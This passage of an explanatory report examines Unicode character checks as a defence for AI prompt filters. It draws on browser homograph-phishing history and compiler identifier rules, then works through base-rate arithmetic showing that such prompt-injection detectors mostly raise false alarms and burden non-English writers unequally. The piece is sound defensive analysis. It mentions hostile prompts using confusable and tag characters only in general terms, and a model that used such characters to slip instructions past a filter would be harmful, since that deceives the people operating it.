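Without that check, Chrome and Firefox displayed a name made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes as if it were English. In 2017, wvsrk1lx's report to Mozilla, *IDN Phishing using whole-script confusables on Windows and Linux*, showed a copy of apple.com that looked identical in the address bar. According to CIO, Google fixed the problem in Chrome 58 by showing a name in punycode if all of its characters look Latin.

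The new check was much narrower than the one Shin had rejected. A Mozilla engineer explained in the discussion that Chrome compared the Cyrillic letters in a name with a set of 22 look-alikes. A name passed if it had at least one Cyrillic letter outside the set or a Cyrillic top-level domain. The check still affected about 2,800 more .com names. The same engineer asked how many of these were legitimate and how many were demonstrations of the attack, but nobody in the discussion had an answer.

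Mozilla's Gervase Markham opposed the change. He argued that some registries give a name and its look-alikes to the same owner, so people may have bought Cyrillic names in good faith and built businesses on them. He also argued that a browser makes Cyrillic a second-class script if it treats Cyrillic words as suspicious for resembling Latin ones, and that Russians would have an equal right to distrust Latin if they had invented the internet. He wanted registries to stop selling deceptive names, and said he had never seen anyone lose anything of value to this trick.

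Others replied that users can't choose which registry an attacker uses. If two addresses look the same, a person can't tell which site has asked for their password. Chrome's large market share also meant that most visitors would see the affected names in punycode whatever Firefox did. Sophos reported that some people at Mozilla thought a little cultural insensitivity towards a few names was acceptable if it made phishing harder.

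Several people suggested that browsers display Cyrillic only to people who had chosen a language written in Cyrillic. Chrome had once worked this way. Markham objected that many people run their computers in English but read Russian, or share a computer with someone who does. The owner of a Russian site would never know which customers saw its name and which saw gibberish. The method also would not protect Russian readers, because the two versions of "apple" look just as similar to them.

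Most of the people who complained felt exposed to phishing. By a later count, the report had 23 duplicates and 86 people following it. None of the visible comments came from an owner of one of the 2,800 names. Those owners may still have had complaints, since a small business in Bulgaria whose address turned into a string of letters and digits would probably not know to look in an English-language bug tracker. Krebs on Security (2018) still described Firefox as the exception among the major browsers, and gave Mozilla's reason as the same wish not to slight the non-Western world.

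By the Mozilla engineer's account, Chrome's 2017 check would have shown a .ru name made entirely of look-alike letters in punycode. Chrome now exempts top-level domains with many Cyrillic names, including .ru and .ua, according to Chromium's *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*. The document also describes a full-page warning for addresses that resemble a popular site or one the user has recently visited. That warning doesn't appear for sites the user visits often, or after the user has clicked "Ignore".

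Even this warning can flag a legitimate address. A company may register an accented version of its own name so that nobody else can, and Chrome may then warn visitors against it. Chromium tells such owners to redirect the extra address to the main one, but they have to read its documentation to learn this.

### Compilers and program code

Program code raises the same conflict, except that a compiler has access to every name in the program. After the Trojan Source attack, the Unicode Consortium set up a working group on the subject. Its first results, from September 2022, included a fuller example of how an editor can display code in an order that doesn't mislead (Unicode Consortium, 2023). Better display has an advantage over any ban because it doesn't trigger warnings for programmers who write names in Hebrew or Arabic.

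Leroy (2022), in *Mixed-script detection in identifier chunks*, proposed testing parts of a name separately, to find confusing mixtures of scripts while accepting those that arise for good linguistic reasons. If underscores count as boundaries, λ_max passes because each part uses only one script. Leroy expected only some improvement for technical names. A variable such as Δt, for example, would still be flagged because it mixes Greek and Latin with no boundary between them. He considered comparing all the names in use with one another a more thorough defence against imitation. That method would flag Δt only if the program also contained a name that looked the same.

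WG14's *C Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39 v2*, a proposal for the C language, favours an error over a warning for names that break the script rules, on the grounds that security is at stake. Programmers could still write in their own language, provided it is commonly written and they don't mix it with others. The Unicode Consortium, by contrast, says that requiring a single script for names in programs can be inappropriate, and recommends comparing how the names look. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (Leroy and Davis, 2024) treats usability as a concern alongside security.

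An error stops the program from compiling until someone renames the variable. This is a nuisance for the author of Δt, and it can be worse for someone who only wants to use another person's code. A warning is less disruptive for both, but if a build prints hundreds of harmless warnings, people can miss one that matters.

### Why prompts would trigger more alarms

Chrome's rate of 0.2 per cent is probably far below the rate to expect for prompts, because registries had already refused many of the names that the rules would have flagged. Chromium notes that .com, .net and .org accept no mixture of Latin with another script, except Chinese, Japanese or Korean. When Shin proposed a stricter mixing rule in *IDN script mixing policy*, he recalled that it would affect no .com names. That result reflects the registry's rules and is little evidence of what people write without such restrictions.

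Counts of mixed-script words and invisible characters in each language's web pages, encyclopedias and chat logs would be a better guide. Shin gave no count, but his impression was that words mixing Latin with Hebrew, Arabic, Devanagari, Armenian or Georgian are very rare on web pages, if they occur at all. Edited pages may also differ from chat messages, in which people attach prepositions to brand names without a hyphen.

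Prompts also give a check more chances to raise a false alarm, because a domain name is one word or a few and a prompt can contain hundreds. If, for illustration, a check wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of words, independently of each other, a 200-word prompt would have a chance of 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or 33 per cent, of containing at least one flagged word. At the .xyz rate of 0.024 per cent, the chance would still be about 5 per cent. Real false alarms would cluster, because a person who writes TNFα once will write it again, so fewer prompts would be affected but the same people would be flagged repeatedly.

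Russian words in capitals can also cause false alarms. Browsers display domain names in lower case, where many Cyrillic letters look distinct from Latin ones, but the capitals in МОСКВА ("Moscow") and НЕТ ("no") all look Latin. A check like Chrome's would flag both words in a Russian prompt unless it took the rest of the sentence into account.

### When attacks are rare

A detector can seem accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million prompts, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

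It finds 95 attacks and misses 5. One per cent of the other 9,999,900 prompts is 99,999. The precision is therefore

95 / (95 + 99,999) = 0.00095, or about 0.1 per cent.

For each real attack, someone has to deal with more than a thousand false alarms. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 99,999 | 0.09% |
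| The detector catches every attack | 100 | 99,999 | 0.10% |
| It wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| One prompt in 100 is hostile | 95,000 | 99,000 | 49% |

Catching more attacks hardly changes the precision. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of 100 raises precision a great deal, but more than nine alarms in ten are still false. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless prompt in 105,000.

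The last row shows why the same detector may be useful in one place and useless in another. A mailbox that collects reported scams could easily contain one hostile message in a hundred. A general chatbot probably receives far fewer, except during an attack, when the proportion may rise for a day or two. A rule for tag characters would also do better than one for mixed scripts because it would raise far fewer false alarms.

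### When one group gets most of the alarms

Rates can differ greatly between languages even when the average is 1 per cent. Suppose that, of the same invented total, 9 million prompts are in English and 1 million are in other languages, and that the detector finds attacks equally well in both groups.

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 9,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hostile prompts | 80 | 20 |
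| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| True alarms | 76 | 19 |
| False alarms | about 45,000 | about 55,000 |
| Precision | 0.17% | 0.03% |

The overall false-positive rate is still 1 per cent. But the smaller group writes a tenth of the prompts and receives more than half of the false alarms, and its harmless prompts are eleven times as likely to be flagged as harmless English ones. A flagged prompt from this group is also less likely to be hostile than a flagged English one, even though the group's attack rate in the example is more than twice the English rate.

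False alarms are probably spread even more unevenly within the group. A rate of 5.5 per cent could mean that everyone gets an occasional false alarm, or that 5.5 per cent of users get one every time. Fixed character rules tend to produce the second pattern, because a user such as the Avar speaker without a palochka key will keep typing the same Latin I.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms but make the imbalance worse. Suppose the service passes all flagged prompts to a safety classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless English and 20 per cent of harmless text in the other languages. Kabir and colleagues found a gap about this large between Bangla script and romanised Bangla when they tested Llama Guard 3. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, about 450 false alarms remain in English and 11,000 in the other languages. The total falls by almost 90 per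 cent, but the smaller group's share of it rises from 55 to 96 per cent, which a company that tracked only the total would miss.

### What cleaning loses

A program that cleans every prompt raises no alarms, so a false-positive rate doesn't include its mistakes. For example, NFKC changes numbers in ways that a reader of the cleaned text can't detect.

| Written | After NFKC | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
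| x² | x2 | a variable called x2 |
| 2⁵ | 25 | twenty-five instead of 32 |
| 10⁻³ | 10−3 | seven instead of 0.001 |
| 1½ | 11⁄2 | eleven halves instead of one and a half |

A language model may repair some of these from context. For example, x² is easy to guess in a sentence about the area of a square, but 1½ is harder to guess in a recipe or a dose.

Normalising text can also cause false alarms. The micro sign in "5 µg" belongs to no particular script, so the unit passes the mixed-script test. NFKC normalisation replaces the sign with the Greek letter mu, which looks the same, and "μg" then mixes Greek with Latin. A program that normalises text before testing it therefore flags an ordinary dose.

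NFKC changes text in some languages much more than in others. The Thai word ทำ ("do") ends in a vowel sign that NFKC always splits into two characters. The sign is so common that comparing a text before and after NFKC would flag most Thai prompts of any length. A social media post with styled letters loses comparatively little, because NFKC removes the bold or handwritten lettering but keeps the words.

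Replacing look-alike characters can change what a question is about. The confusables table lists the Greek ν as a look-alike of v and ρ as a look-alike of p. Replacing ν in E = hν turns a frequency into what looks like a speed, and replacing ρ in a question about fluids turns density into what a physicist would read as pressure. The cleaning program in *DeBERTa-ConPara* deletes all format characters, which removes the joiners from Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala text. The harm is limited because that program prepares text for a detector, but the same step applied to a chatbot's input would alter the user's question.

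### Warning, changing and refusing

The table puts invented figures on three ways of responding to 100,000 false alarms.

| Response | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the user can dismiss | 5 seconds of attention each | 139 hours |
| Silent change to the text | 1 in 100 changes alters the meaning | 1,000 wrongly read questions |
| Refusal | 1 user in 5 gives up | 20,000 unanswered questions |

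Who can correct a false alarm also depends on how the filter responds. A user who gets a warning knows what happened and can carry on. After a refusal, the user knows that something went wrong but perhaps not what, and advice to "remove unusual characters" doesn't help a person who can't see any. If the filter silently changes the text, the user gets an answer to a different question and will probably blame the model. The people who run the filter then receive no complaint, so they may never learn that it does harm.

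With more than a thousand false alarms for every attack, users would soon learn to dismiss warnings without reading them. Chrome reduces the number of warnings by not showing them for familiar sites, but it remembers a click on "Ignore" only for the current tab. A chatbot could remember for longer that a particular user writes Persian or types chemical formulas, but this would reduce privacy somewhat, and an attacker could take over a trusted account.

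The Unicode Consortium suggests different treatment for registering a name and for looking one up. Someone who tries to register a flagged name may get a "soft no", a refusal they can appeal with more information. For a lookup, a questionable character should be only one of several factors in deciding whether to notify the user. A prompt is closer to a lookup, since people want an answer within seconds and won't wait for an appeal. The prompt box could show the suspicious characters and let the user send the text as written. But that helps only when the user wrote the text, because someone who sees a notice about characters from a web page or a calendar invitation may not know whether they belong there.
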